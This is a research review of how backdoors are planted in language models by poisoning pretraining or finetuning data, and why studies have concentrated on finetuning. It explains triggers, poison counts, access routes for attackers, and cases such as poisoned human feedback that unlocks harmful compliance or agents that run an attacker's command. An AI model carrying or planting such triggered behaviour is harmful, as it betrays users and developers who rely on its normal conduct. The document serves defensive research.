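# Backdoors inserted into language models during pretraining and during finetuning, and why research has concentrated on finetuning

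## How language models are trained and where a backdoor can enter

A backdoor in a language model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a model might answer questions sensibly but produce gibberish whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. Attackers usually plant a backdoor in a model by data poisoning, which means adding or altering examples in its training data.

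Developers train a large language model in stages that use very different data, and an attacker can poison the data in more than one stage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mixed a few hundred poisoned documents into a large text corpus for pretraining, the first and longest stage. In separate experiments, they mixed poisoned examples into a small dataset for finetuning, which is further training of an existing model. Both methods produced models that misbehave when given a trigger, but different attackers would use them. An attacker may be able to poison a pretraining corpus just by putting pages on the public web and waiting for a crawler to collect them. To poison a finetuning dataset, an attacker has to influence the people who write or choose its examples, or else have the model's weights and run the finetuning.

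### The training sequence

Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the clearest accounts of training come from open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a model family at the Allen Institute for AI, down to the individual datasets.

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. For Olmo 3, this text came to 5.9 trillion tokens. About 76% came from web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and most of the rest came from scientific PDFs and code repositories. Software did nearly all the selection. It reduced 252.6 billion crawled documents to 9.7 billion using blocklists, crude rules about length and symbols, language detection and several rounds of deduplication. A classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality, and the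 best could appear up to seven times in the final mix. Nobody could check a corpus this large page by page, which is why Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, call such datasets "to some degree unverifiable".

Many developers then add a midtraining phase, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as a phase between pretraining and post-training. It uses less data than pretraining, but of higher quality. The Olmo 3 team spent 100 billion tokens on it and chose the sources by running short training trials on each candidate. Much of the mix consists of maths problems, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning that other models wrote. But a little over a quarter is still web pages, and another 6% is Reddit threads that a model rewrote as quiz questions, so text by strangers still gets in. *Mid-Training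 of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes another model whose midtraining mix was 60% ordinary pretraining data. The last stage of base training teaches Olmo 3 to handle long documents, and two thirds of the tokens in that stage come from the midtraining mix.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable one. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers, and a program or a judge model scores them. An attacker poisoning the RL stage would have to tamper with the prompts or the scoring, since the dataset mostly contains no finished answers to imitate.

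The volume of data falls steeply over the course of training. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 with Instella-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter model that *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes in similar detail.

| Stage | Data | Olmo 3 (7B) | Instella-MoE | Training that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly web pages; papers, code | 5.9 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion tokens | All later stages |
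| Midtraining | Filtered web text, synthetic maths, code, instructions | 100 billion tokens | About 100 billion tokens | Long-document training, then post-training |
| Long-document training | Long texts and more midtraining data | 50 billion tokens | About 214 billion tokens | Post-training |
| SFT | Example answers | 2.27 million examples | About 2.9 million examples | DPO and RL |
| DPO | Preferred and rejected answers | 200,000 pairs | 150,000 pairs | RL |
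| RL | Prompts with automatic scoring | About 105,000 prompts | 29,800 prompts | A short distillation stage for Instella-MoE; otherwise only what users add |

Pretraining also costs more than post-training. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days of base training on up to 1,024 processors and about nine days of post-training. An experimenter who wants to poison pretraining has to pay for some version of that base training.

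Developers often train models mostly on data that someone else selected. Liu and colleagues took their midtraining mix, preference pairs, RL prompts and most of their SFT examples from the Olmo 3 releases. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a pretraining corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of it from the Nemotron datasets that NVIDIA publishes. The Olmo 3 team drew most of its SFT prompts from public collections and had other companies' models write many of the answers. A poisoned example in a popular public dataset could therefore end up in several models whose developers had no contact with the attacker or with one another.

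The order of post-training stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models stage by stage, lists Apertus 1.5 as going through SFT, RL, DPO and then a further alignment stage, while one variant of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to RL. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family in which three models received SFT after RL. The order matters because later clean training may weaken a backdoor. Poison in an SFT set is followed by further stages in some pipelines and by none in others, whereas poison in a pretraining corpus always comes before all of post-training.

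### Triggers, target behaviours and success rates

The target behaviour is whatever the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger appears. Experimenters have trained models to produce gibberish, switch from English to German, repeat a private prompt, or comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents (models whose output a computer executes) to run an attacker's command.

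Triggers vary just as much. The classic kind is a rare string that nobody types by accident, so the attacker must later place it where the model will read it. Hu and colleagues also used a class of ordinary-looking file paths that the victim's own request would supply. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists subtler triggers: a sentence structure, a writing style such as mock-archaic English, a topic, or a pattern spread over several turns of conversation.

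The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered tests in which the target behaviour appears. Studies score this very differently. For the language switch, Souly and colleagues counted the share of triggered outputs that changed language. For gibberish, they measured the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability that a model assigns to the average token, and treated a rise above 50 as success. Zhang and colleagues instead classed a response as gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the attacker's command. They reasoned that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

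Counting a backdoor as successful if any of 32 attempts succeeds can greatly raise its reported success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)³², so a backdoor that fires on 5% of single attempts scores about 81%. Real attempts at one prompt are not independent, so the gap will usually be smaller. Hu and colleagues also report single-attempt figures, and anyone comparing studies needs to check which kind of figure each one uses.

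Ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor because their questions do not contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues tested this on 4-billion-parameter models. After pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on ordinary shell tasks, and when the trigger was removed from the attack prompts, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. Zhang and colleagues found that models with a gibberish backdoor could not be distinguished from clean ones by perplexity when the trigger was absent.

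A tester who tries a phrase similar to the trigger is also unlikely to find the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested models on prompts containing a similar but wrong trigger. The share of these prompts on which the model behaved normally, which they call "near-trigger accuracy", stayed high.

### How training ties a rule to a rare feature

Training on a mixture of normal and poisoned text doesn't have to produce a model that is slightly bad all the time. A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows why.

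Let *t* be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The model gives the target behaviour a score *s* = *b* + *v·t*, and converts the score into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Here *b* is the general inclination towards the target behaviour, and *v* is the extra inclination that the trigger adds. Let *y* be 1 if a training example shows the target behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Gradient training nudges each number in the direction that makes the example more probable, and for this model the nudges work out as:

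- change in *b*, proportional to (*y* − *p*)
- change in *v*, proportional to (*y* − *p*)·*t*

A poisoned example has *y* = 1 and *t* = 1, so it pushes both *b* and *v* up. A clean example has *y* = 0 and *t* = 0, so it pushes *b* down but leaves *v* unchanged, because the change to *v* is multiplied by *t*. Over many examples, the clean data keep *b* low while *v* rises with nothing to push it down. For example, training might arrive at *b* = −7 and *v* = 14. The target behaviour then has a probability of about 0.1% without the trigger and 99.9% with it.

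The factor (*y* − *p*), which measures how wrong the model currently is, also explains how a handful of examples can have an outsized effect. When the model already predicts a clean example well, the factor is close to zero and the example changes the model little. The model's predictions on the first poisoned examples are almost completely wrong, so each one changes the model almost as much as a single example can.

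Attackers who poison finetuning data can deliberately sharpen the contrast between examples with and without the trigger. In their finetuning experiments, Souly and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful requests with the trigger, each followed by an answer, and harmful requests without it, each followed by a refusal. Only the trigger then predicted whether to comply. Attackers have less control over this contrast in pretraining, although the billions of ordinary documents in the corpus provide some of it by showing the model text without the trigger.

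In a real model, the backdoor shares parameters with everything else the model has learned, so clean training gradually weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted the language switch in Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then kept training it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate (ASR) drifted down from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they did not offer an explanation because they had so few runs.

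A backdoor that survives such training is called persistent, a term that also has looser and stricter definitions. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect, compared with clean models, after SFT and DPO. By that standard, a backdoor is persistent even if its success rate falls from 100% to 10% during this training.

### Poisoning rate and poison count

Studies report either the poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples, or the poisoning rate, which is their share of the training data. A hundred poisoned examples take the attacker the same work whatever the size of the dataset, but they are 1% of a set of 10,000 and 0.01% of a set of 1,000,000. In Olmo 3, they would be about 0.004% of the supervised finetuning examples, or 0.0000026% of the 3.87 billion pretraining documents.

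Measuring poisoned data as a rate or as a count reflects an assumption about what the attacker needs. If success depends on the rate, the attacker must poison more data as the corpus grows. Zhang and colleagues note that a rate of 0.1% means a billion poisoned tokens for every trillion in the dataset. But the experiments of Souly and colleagues suggest that success depends on the count, in which case a larger corpus offers little protection and gives the attacker more places to hide poisoned data. Rates also differ by unit. Zhang and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, set theirs as shares of tokens, which differ from shares of documents whenever the poisoned documents are longer or shorter than average.

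### Where the poison can enter

The clearest case is poison in the pretraining corpus, where the attacker writes documents and controls nothing else. In the set-ups of Zhang and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, can't decide when in training the documents appear, and can't influence post-training. In this report, "pretraining backdoor" means a backdoor of this kind, caused by poison in the data used for pretraining itself.

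It is nearly as clear how poison could enter a finetuning set. It might come from a contractor who writes example answers, a volunteer who uploads a public dataset, or a customer who finetunes a model through a company's interface. Souly and colleagues think attackers could infiltrate contractors, but add that the feasibility of attacks at this stage "is less well studied".

Released checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause confusion about when a backdoor was inserted. Someone can download a clean model, finetune a backdoor into it or edit its weights directly, and upload the result as a "pretrained model". This backdoor was added after pretraining, so the model didn't have to learn it among trillions of clean tokens, but the attacker needed full control of the weights. The next person to download the model still receives the backdoor with it, and Zhou and colleagues classify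 weight editing as a pretraining attack. Experiments of this kind are evidence about tampering with the supply of models, but they provide little evidence about what a poisoned web page can do.

Continued pretraining falls between pretraining and finetuning, because its data and training objective resemble those of pretraining but it starts from an existing model, as finetuning does. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of Composer 2, a coding model, trained an existing model, Kimi K2.5, further on a large mix of data dominated by code before applying SFT and RL. Poison in that mix, or in a midtraining mix, deserves its own label. The Pythia experiments by Souly and colleagues imitate pretraining more closely. The researchers resumed the original run from its halfway point, with the saved state of the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), so the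 poison arrived in the middle of an ordinary pretraining run.

Some poisoning produces no backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to prefer one brand of product over another or to get a geographical comparison wrong. These changes have no trigger, so they affect every user who asks the relevant question, and anyone who asks it can find them. The distinction can be hard to draw, because a topic can serve as a trigger, and a false belief about printers also appears only when printers come up. A workable test is whether the model answers the same question normally when the trigger is absent. A model with a planted false belief does not, since it is wrong however the question is phrased. Hu and colleagues provide a hybrid case. Some of their poisoned documents never demonstrate the target behaviour and only state, in ordinary prose, that a certain trigger calls for a certain command.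 The model acquires something like a false belief, but this is still a backdoor because the belief is a conditional rule and the agent works normally without the trigger.

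## What literature surveys show about the dominance of finetuning attacks

Most published backdoor attacks on language models insert the backdoor by finetuning, and very few studies have poisoned an actual pretraining run. Literature surveys support this, but their numbers need careful reading because the surveys classify attacks differently, and some apply the label "pre-training" to attacks that don't modify a pretraining corpus.

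### Counts by training stage

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, made the most methodical search. They queried Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for work in computer science and linguistics from 2018 onwards, including preprints. A paper had to contain a term from each of three lists: one for poisoning (such as "backdoor" or "trojan"), one for language models, and one for training (such as "pretrain" or "finetune"). The reviewers screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and excluded attacks that work only through prompts or only at test time, which left 65 papers.

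They recorded 34 traits of these papers, including the stage that each attack targets, but published no count by stage. They did report that 35 papers deal with whether an attack survives defences, 28 with how much poison it needs, and 23 with whether it survives further finetuning. Their bibliography also omits the study by Zhang and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on poisoned text, even though its title has a term from each of the three lists. The search may have ended before that study appeared in October 2024.

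The survey *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough count. It sorts attacks by stage and by the access the attacker needs, and lists two papers under pretraining and 18 under the later stages that change a model's weights. One of the two pretraining papers is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors and then tried to remove them with safety training. But Zhang and colleagues point out that all the poisoning in that study happened after pretraining. Reclassifying it leaves at most one pretraining study and 19 on later stages.

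The pattern is similar in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). Its section on language models cites 12 attacks on finetuning, preference training and related methods, and three works on pretraining. None of the three involved training a language model on poisoned text. One concerns CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, and another image generators. The third describes how an attacker could alter web datasets through expired links and short-lived Wikipedia edits, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from the altered data.

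In *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) divide attacks by whether the attacker finetunes all of a model's parameters, a small set of them, or none. They remark that attacks "frequently target the fine-tuning phase". Because they have no category for pretraining, their survey can't measure how far research favours finetuning attacks, but it is evidence of what specialists in 2024 considered the normal way to insert a backdoor.

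Interest in pretraining has grown since then. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes the stage as "increasingly recognized" as a weak point. But there are still few experiments. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues named two earlier studies, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Souly and colleagues, as the closest to their own work on pretraining, and noted that both had tested only the text that chatbots produce. Souly and colleagues cite one more, in which Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues got a model to learn a secret response that never appears in its training text. Meanwhile, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) is a whole survey about finetuning.

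### Attacks that surveys file under "pre-training"

Zhou and colleagues' survey of 31 attacks seems to contradict this. They label 13 as pre-training, 12 as finetuning and six as inference, meaning that the attacker acts through the input to a finished model. By these labels, pretraining attacks are slightly more common than finetuning attacks. The table sorts the 13 attacks labelled pre-training by what the attacker does.

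| What the attacker does | Attacks labelled "pre-training" |
|---|---|
| Edits the weights of a finished model | BadEdit, MEGen |
| Hides the backdoor in the model's architecture | The "architectural backdoor" |
| Alters the model's internal activations | TA2 |
| Searches for prompts that make a model misbehave | GCG, GCQ, GBRT |
| Finetunes an existing model with a low-memory method | CBA |
| Rewrites training examples for text classifiers | LLMBkd |
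| Passes a backdoor from a small model to a larger one | ATBA |
| Attacks existing models such as BERT, GPT-2 or ChatGPT in other ways | trojanLM, SynGhost, ALANCA |

As Zhou and colleagues describe them, none of the attacks in this list involved pretraining a large language model on a corpus containing poisoned documents. The three prompt-search methods don't train the target model at all. Without these mislabelled cases, the survey matches the others.

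The surveys also disagree about individual attacks. Zhou and colleagues discuss LLMBkd, TARGET and BGMAttack in their section on pre-training, while Zhao and colleagues list them under finetuning. All three attacks use a commercial chatbot to help write the triggers or the poisoned examples. Labels can also conflict within one survey. Zhou and colleagues describe SynGhost among the finetuning attacks but label it pre-training in their overview, and they do the reverse with CODEBREAKER, an attack on code models.

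Much of the confusion comes from the word "pretrained". In 2020, Keita Kurita, Paul Michel and Graham Neubig published *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models*, which Fendley and colleagues count among the earliest poisoning attacks on language models. The attacks targeted models of the same generation as BERT, a small model that Google released in 2018 and that developers usually finetuned into classifiers. Kurita and his colleagues altered the weights of models that were already pretrained, inserting a backdoor designed to still work after a victim finetuned the model for a task such as judging the sentiment of a review.

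Kurita's attack therefore tampers with a released checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues put several other attacks of this kind in their pre-training section, including one that plants the backdoor below the top layers because finetuning mostly changes those. These attackers could adjust the weights until the backdoor worked, which someone who posts a poisoned web page cannot do.

Fendley and colleagues offer a better way to sort these cases, by distinguishing data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies data and the victim does the training, while in model poisoning, the attacker controls the training and hands over the resulting model. This distinction is separate from the training stage. Kurita's attack is model poisoning applied to a pretrained checkpoint. A poisoned web page is data poisoning during pretraining, and a contractor who adds bad examples to a supervised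 finetuning dataset is poisoning data during finetuning. A survey that reported both the stage and the type of control would settle most of these disputes.

### The cost of pretraining

Zhang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the high cost of pretraining a large model, which led earlier researchers to confine themselves to post-training. A common rule of thumb for estimating the difference is that training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Each token requires about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to calculate the prediction, and about four more to calculate how the weights should change.

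The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion parameters and saw 260 billion tokens. For comparison, take a model with 8 billion parameters and finetune it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in all:

- pretraining: 6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (2.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations
- finetuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

The pretraining run takes about 85,000 times as much computation as the finetuning. A single data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the finetuning in ten minutes and the pretraining in about 19 months.

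Researchers usually need more than one run, because they want to vary the amount of poison and repeat each setting with different random seeds. Souly and colleagues tested three poison counts on each of eight combinations of model size and dataset size, and repeated every setting with three seeds, for a total of 72 pretrained models. By the rule of thumb, training all 72 took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, as many as a million of the finetuning runs above. The nine runs of the 13-billion-parameter model account for over 70% of that total.

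The cost of pretraining also limits what researchers can test. Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but they could afford to look for the lowest effective rate with only one. They chose the most potent attack, which makes the model produce gibberish. They also trained on only about 5% of the tokens in the full dataset.

Outsiders can still pretrain small models. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is 180 times as many as the finetuning example, but the same chip would finish in 30 hours, which many university groups could manage. But a model this small makes a poor assistant, so researchers can't use it to test whether a backdoor would make a capable assistant do something harmful. Finetuning avoids this problem because researchers can start with a capable model that someone else has already paid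 to pretrain.

Even finetuning is expensive for the largest models, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes a "weak-to-strong" attack designed to avoid finetuning all the parameters of a very large model. The attacker puts the backdoor into a small model and transfers it to the large one, with success rates close to 100%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the growing popularity of attacks that update few parameters, or none, to their lower demand for computing power. Pretraining costs even more than finetuning, which probably helps explain why researchers seldom did it.

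### Measuring a backdoor in a base model

A pretraining experiment would be awkward even with unlimited compute, because many backdoors have no noticeable effect in a base model. For example, a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests matters only if the model would otherwise refuse. A base model hasn't learned to refuse, and it continues harmful text much as it continues any other text.

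Suppose a base model complies with 90% of harmful requests when the trigger is absent. A perfect backdoor raises this to 100% when the trigger is present, a gain of 10 points that could easily be mistaken for noise. If safety training first lowers the rate without the trigger to 2%, a perfect backdoor produces a gain of 98 points, which would be obvious.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and a switch of language as the target behaviours in their pretraining experiments because both are visible in a base model, so they could follow the backdoor as it formed during the run. Zhang and colleagues included a backdoor to bypass refusals, but their attacks mostly targeted conversations, and they could give only example outputs for the base models. They had to put every model through SFT and DPO before they could measure the attacks' effects.

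Post-training makes the backdoor measurable, but it also makes a negative result harder to interpret. With a refusal backdoor, the researcher has no useful success rate from before post-training for comparison. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent increase in unsafe answers after post-training and concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. But they also noted that the trigger often made the model's output incoherent, and that their briefly trained models may have been unable to answer unsafe requests coherently. It is hard to tell from the final success rate alone whether safety training erased the backdoor or the model never properly learned it.

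The problem hardly arises with finetuning. Souly and colleagues started their finetuning experiments from a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so they could test the backdoor straight away. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports new tests of BackdoorUnalign, an attack meant to undo a model's safety training. The tests covered three base models, with two instruction-tuned models added to see what difference alignment made.

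Training an agent involves even more steps. Hu and colleagues wanted to test whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent carry out an action, so they needed the backdoor to survive the entire agent-training pipeline, which someone who finetunes a finished agent can skip.

### Materials and habits

Finetuning experiments also require little beyond freely available models and data. Fendley and colleagues note that Hugging Face, a website for sharing both, hosts more than 100,000 public datasets, and that users have downloaded its four most popular models over 250 million times. A researcher can combine one of those models with a dataset in an afternoon. Researchers can also finetune a model whose weights are secret if its owner sells finetuning as a service. Souly and colleagues, for example, repeated some of their experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

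Researchers who study pretraining have far fewer materials to work with. He and colleagues observe that even developers who release their weights rarely disclose their training data. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the pretraining of most well-known models with a little poison added. The developers of Pythia and Olmo did publish their data and code along with the weights, and much of the pretraining research so far relies on one of these models.

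Convention may also contribute to the focus on finetuning, though the evidence is circumstantial. Zhao and colleagues list the datasets that researchers usually use to test backdoors, along with four public toolkits for backdoor research. The classification datasets include labelled film reviews, product reviews and news articles, and the generation datasets include standard sets for translation and summarisation. Nearly all of these resources suit experiments that finetune an existing model for a task and check whether the trigger changes its answer. The standard definitions also fit this design. Zhao and colleagues define an attack in terms of pairs of inputs and labels, with the attacker choosing the labels of the poisoned inputs, but ordinary pretraining text has no labels.

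These habits are older than large language models. Fendley and colleagues trace much of the field's terminology to research on image classifiers, and He and colleagues complain that most work on language models adapts attacks from older kinds of machine learning. Researchers also seem to choose tests partly because others have used them. The 65 papers test ONION more often than any other defence. It removes words that make a sentence less fluent, and nearly all the attacks defeat it. Fendley and colleagues suggest that it stays popular because it is a familiar baseline.

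It is reasonable to infer that new researchers choose finetuning because it is the usual set-up and they want comparable results. But none of these surveys tests that inference, and researchers could easily have settled on finetuning because pretraining is expensive. If pretraining had been cheap in 2020, the toolkits might look quite different.

### Whether finetuning attacks are more realistic

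Cost, ease of measurement, free materials and habit reflect researchers' convenience, and would produce the same imbalance in the literature even if every real attacker preferred to poison pretraining. Some authors also give a reason based on real risk, arguing that attacks on finetuning are more likely.

Zhou and colleagues argue that most practitioners lack the computing power and data to train a model themselves, so they download one and finetune it. They conclude that poisoning during finetuning is "a more realistic attack in a real-world scenario". Their premise is surely right, since finetuning runs far outnumber pretraining runs. Many of the people who finetune models also have no security team.

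Even if most practitioners finetune a downloaded model, an attacker can't necessarily get at the data they use. He and colleagues point out that users typically collect their own finetuning data, and that these datasets are small enough to check. The attacker would have to upload a poisoned public dataset that people want to use. The popularity of downloaded models is an equally good reason to study pretraining backdoors, because a backdoor from a model's pretraining could reach everyone who builds on that model, provided it survives their finetuning.

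Zhang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They accept that an attacker with access to post-training data can do more damage, but call this access "arguably less practical" because developers often check and curate the data for their own assistants by hand. Hu and colleagues also object that post-training attacks require access that ordinary web users don't have.

Zhou and colleagues consider attacks on a small company or a hobbyist who finetunes a free model on data from the internet, while Zhang and colleagues consider attacks on a large developer that pretrains on web text and keeps its post-training data private. Both could be right about their own case, and then neither stage would be a more realistic target in general. A count of published papers doesn't show which stage is more realistic to attack, since it reflects what researchers chose to study.

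He and colleagues are sceptical of both sides. They think researchers studying attacks at every stage tend to assume, without showing how, that the attacker can alter the data. Filtering, for instance, may keep a poisoned page from reaching the model. Separate studies that directly measure who can access which data are much better evidence here than either side's intuitions.

He and colleagues also stress that later training may weaken a backdoor, which is a problem especially for poison inserted during pretraining. They cite evidence that poison inserted during instruction tuning can lose its effect during preference training. Similarly, Fendley and colleagues reviewed a paper in which reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly reduced the success of an attack on instruction data. Before 2024, then, researchers had a sound scientific reason to doubt that pretraining poisoning would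 work at all, and it was also expensive to test.

Still, this was a reason to run the experiment. The practical obstacles explain more of the focus on finetuning than any judgement about risk does. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiment, say that cost had held back earlier work. The argument that finetuning attacks are more realistic depends on who the victim is. The large number of finetuning papers is therefore weak evidence that finetuning is the more dangerous stage.

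### Cheaper pretraining experiments

Researchers have several ways to study pretraining without doing a full run for each experiment. One is to resume training from an intermediate checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia. Each run in their comparison of poisoning rates lasted 300 steps, about 0.2% of the model's full training, so they could try many mixtures of clean and poisoned data. They could start from intermediate checkpoints only because Pythia's developers had released them.

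In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues imitated pretraining with finetuning, which requires less compute. Zhang and colleagues also cite Dillon Bowen and colleagues, who finetuned fully trained models with LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added parameters. Zhang and colleagues suspect that backdoors from such experiments may behave significantly differently from those inserted during real pretraining.

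Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, carried out ten experiments in a single real pretraining run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, on 210 billion tokens. The experiments covered subjects such as memorisation, mathematical reasoning, privacy and poisoning, and together changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the training data. By the rule of thumb above, the run took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. Ten separate runs would have needed about as much computation as the single 13-billion-parameter run of Souly and colleagues.

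The poisoning experiment repeated two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors, one that makes a model produce gibberish and one that makes it repeat its private prompt. It used 235 million tokens, about 0.11% of the data. As in the original study, the model leaked significantly more of its prompts when the trigger was present. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained models of three other sizes, and the prompt-stealing backdoor worked even in a model with 179 million parameters.

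The experiments might interfere with one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk define them as independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whether it runs alone or alongside any of the others. If they are independent, the effect of one experiment is its outcome in the shared run minus the outcome in a model trained without any experiments, and the original OLMo 2 can serve as that model.

Pretraining a model on every combination of experiments to check for interference would defeat the purpose, so they devised a test that needs less compute. For each experiment, they trained an intermediate checkpoint for a few steps with that experiment's data making up about 1% of the mix, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another, although the test was unsuitable for one of the ten experiments, which covered verbatim memorisation.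 To check that the method can detect interference, they applied it to standard benchmarks, where they expected to find some. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points.

Ten backdoors put into one model can't necessarily be studied separately. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may influence each other, and that the method suits small changes to the data. Their test could also miss complicated interactions among several experiments. It would be risky to combine two backdoors that have similar triggers or the same target behaviour. Sharing a run also doesn't remove the need to repeat training with different seeds. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained each model size only once, so they couldn't measure how much a result would vary from run to run, which Souly and colleagues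 could estimate from their three repetitions. A backdoor against refusals could still be measured only after safety training.

The design may be most useful to organisations that are going to pretrain a large model anyway. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers insert harmless backdoors in their large runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones survive post-training. That would give evidence at a scale no academic group can afford. Bordt and Pawelczyk found few open training runs that contain experiments of any kind, and they suspect that developers are afraid of damaging the model. In their own run the damage was slight. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 55.15% of 10,000 held-out benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the original OLMo 2.

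## Experiments that insert the backdoor during finetuning

A finetuning experiment starts from a model that can already use the language and usually has whatever skill the backdoor behavior requires. The researcher mixes poisoned examples into a dataset of a few thousand, trains the model for minutes or hours, and tests it with and without the trigger. The training examples and the tests share one format, typically a request followed by an answer.

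In these experiments, researchers can vary the number of poisoned examples, the clean data around them, the trigger, the target behaviour, the size of the model and the training that follows. Each run takes little compute, so they can vary several of these at once. For example, *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) tested between 5 and 250 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, with three triggers, and finetuned a fresh copy of the model for each combination.

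### Poisoned instructions and poisoned feedback

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, by Wan, Wallace and colleagues, is one of two studies from 2023 that set the pattern for much of this work. They finetuned models from Google's older T5 family on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, and put 20 to 400 poisoned examples into five of the datasets. The trigger was a well-known name, and the target behaviour was to judge any text containing that name favourably. They tested the models on 13 tasks not used in training. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all the negative texts that mentioned the name, so the backdoor affected tasks well beyond the poisoned ones.

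As few as 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of a dataset this size, could produce such effects. Larger models were easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made the target error more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter model.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The attacker is one of the people comparing answers. They add a trigger to harmful requests and mark the more harmful answer as better.

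Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, was enough to lower the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the attacker had to poison around 5% of the comparisons, over 2,000, before the language model reliably learned the backdoor. Rando and Tramèr attribute the difference to the attacker's lack of control over the final stage, where the language model writes its own answers. The language model has to produce a harmful answer before the corrupted reward model can reward it.

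The attacks behind these figures had different goals, so the figures don't show that human feedback is 20 times harder to poison than instruction data. Rando and Tramèr wanted a backdoor that unlocked any harmful request, which is more ambitious than instilling a favourable opinion of one name. They needed less poison when they restricted the attack to a single harmful topic or trained for longer.

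### Backdoors that contain no harmful answers

An attacker who wants a model to comply with harmful requests can finetune it on harmful requests that contain a trigger, paired with harmful answers. However, a filter may catch the answers. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* that such examples also weaken the model's safety training in general. The finetuned model then complies with many harmful requests even without the trigger, and anyone testing it would notice.

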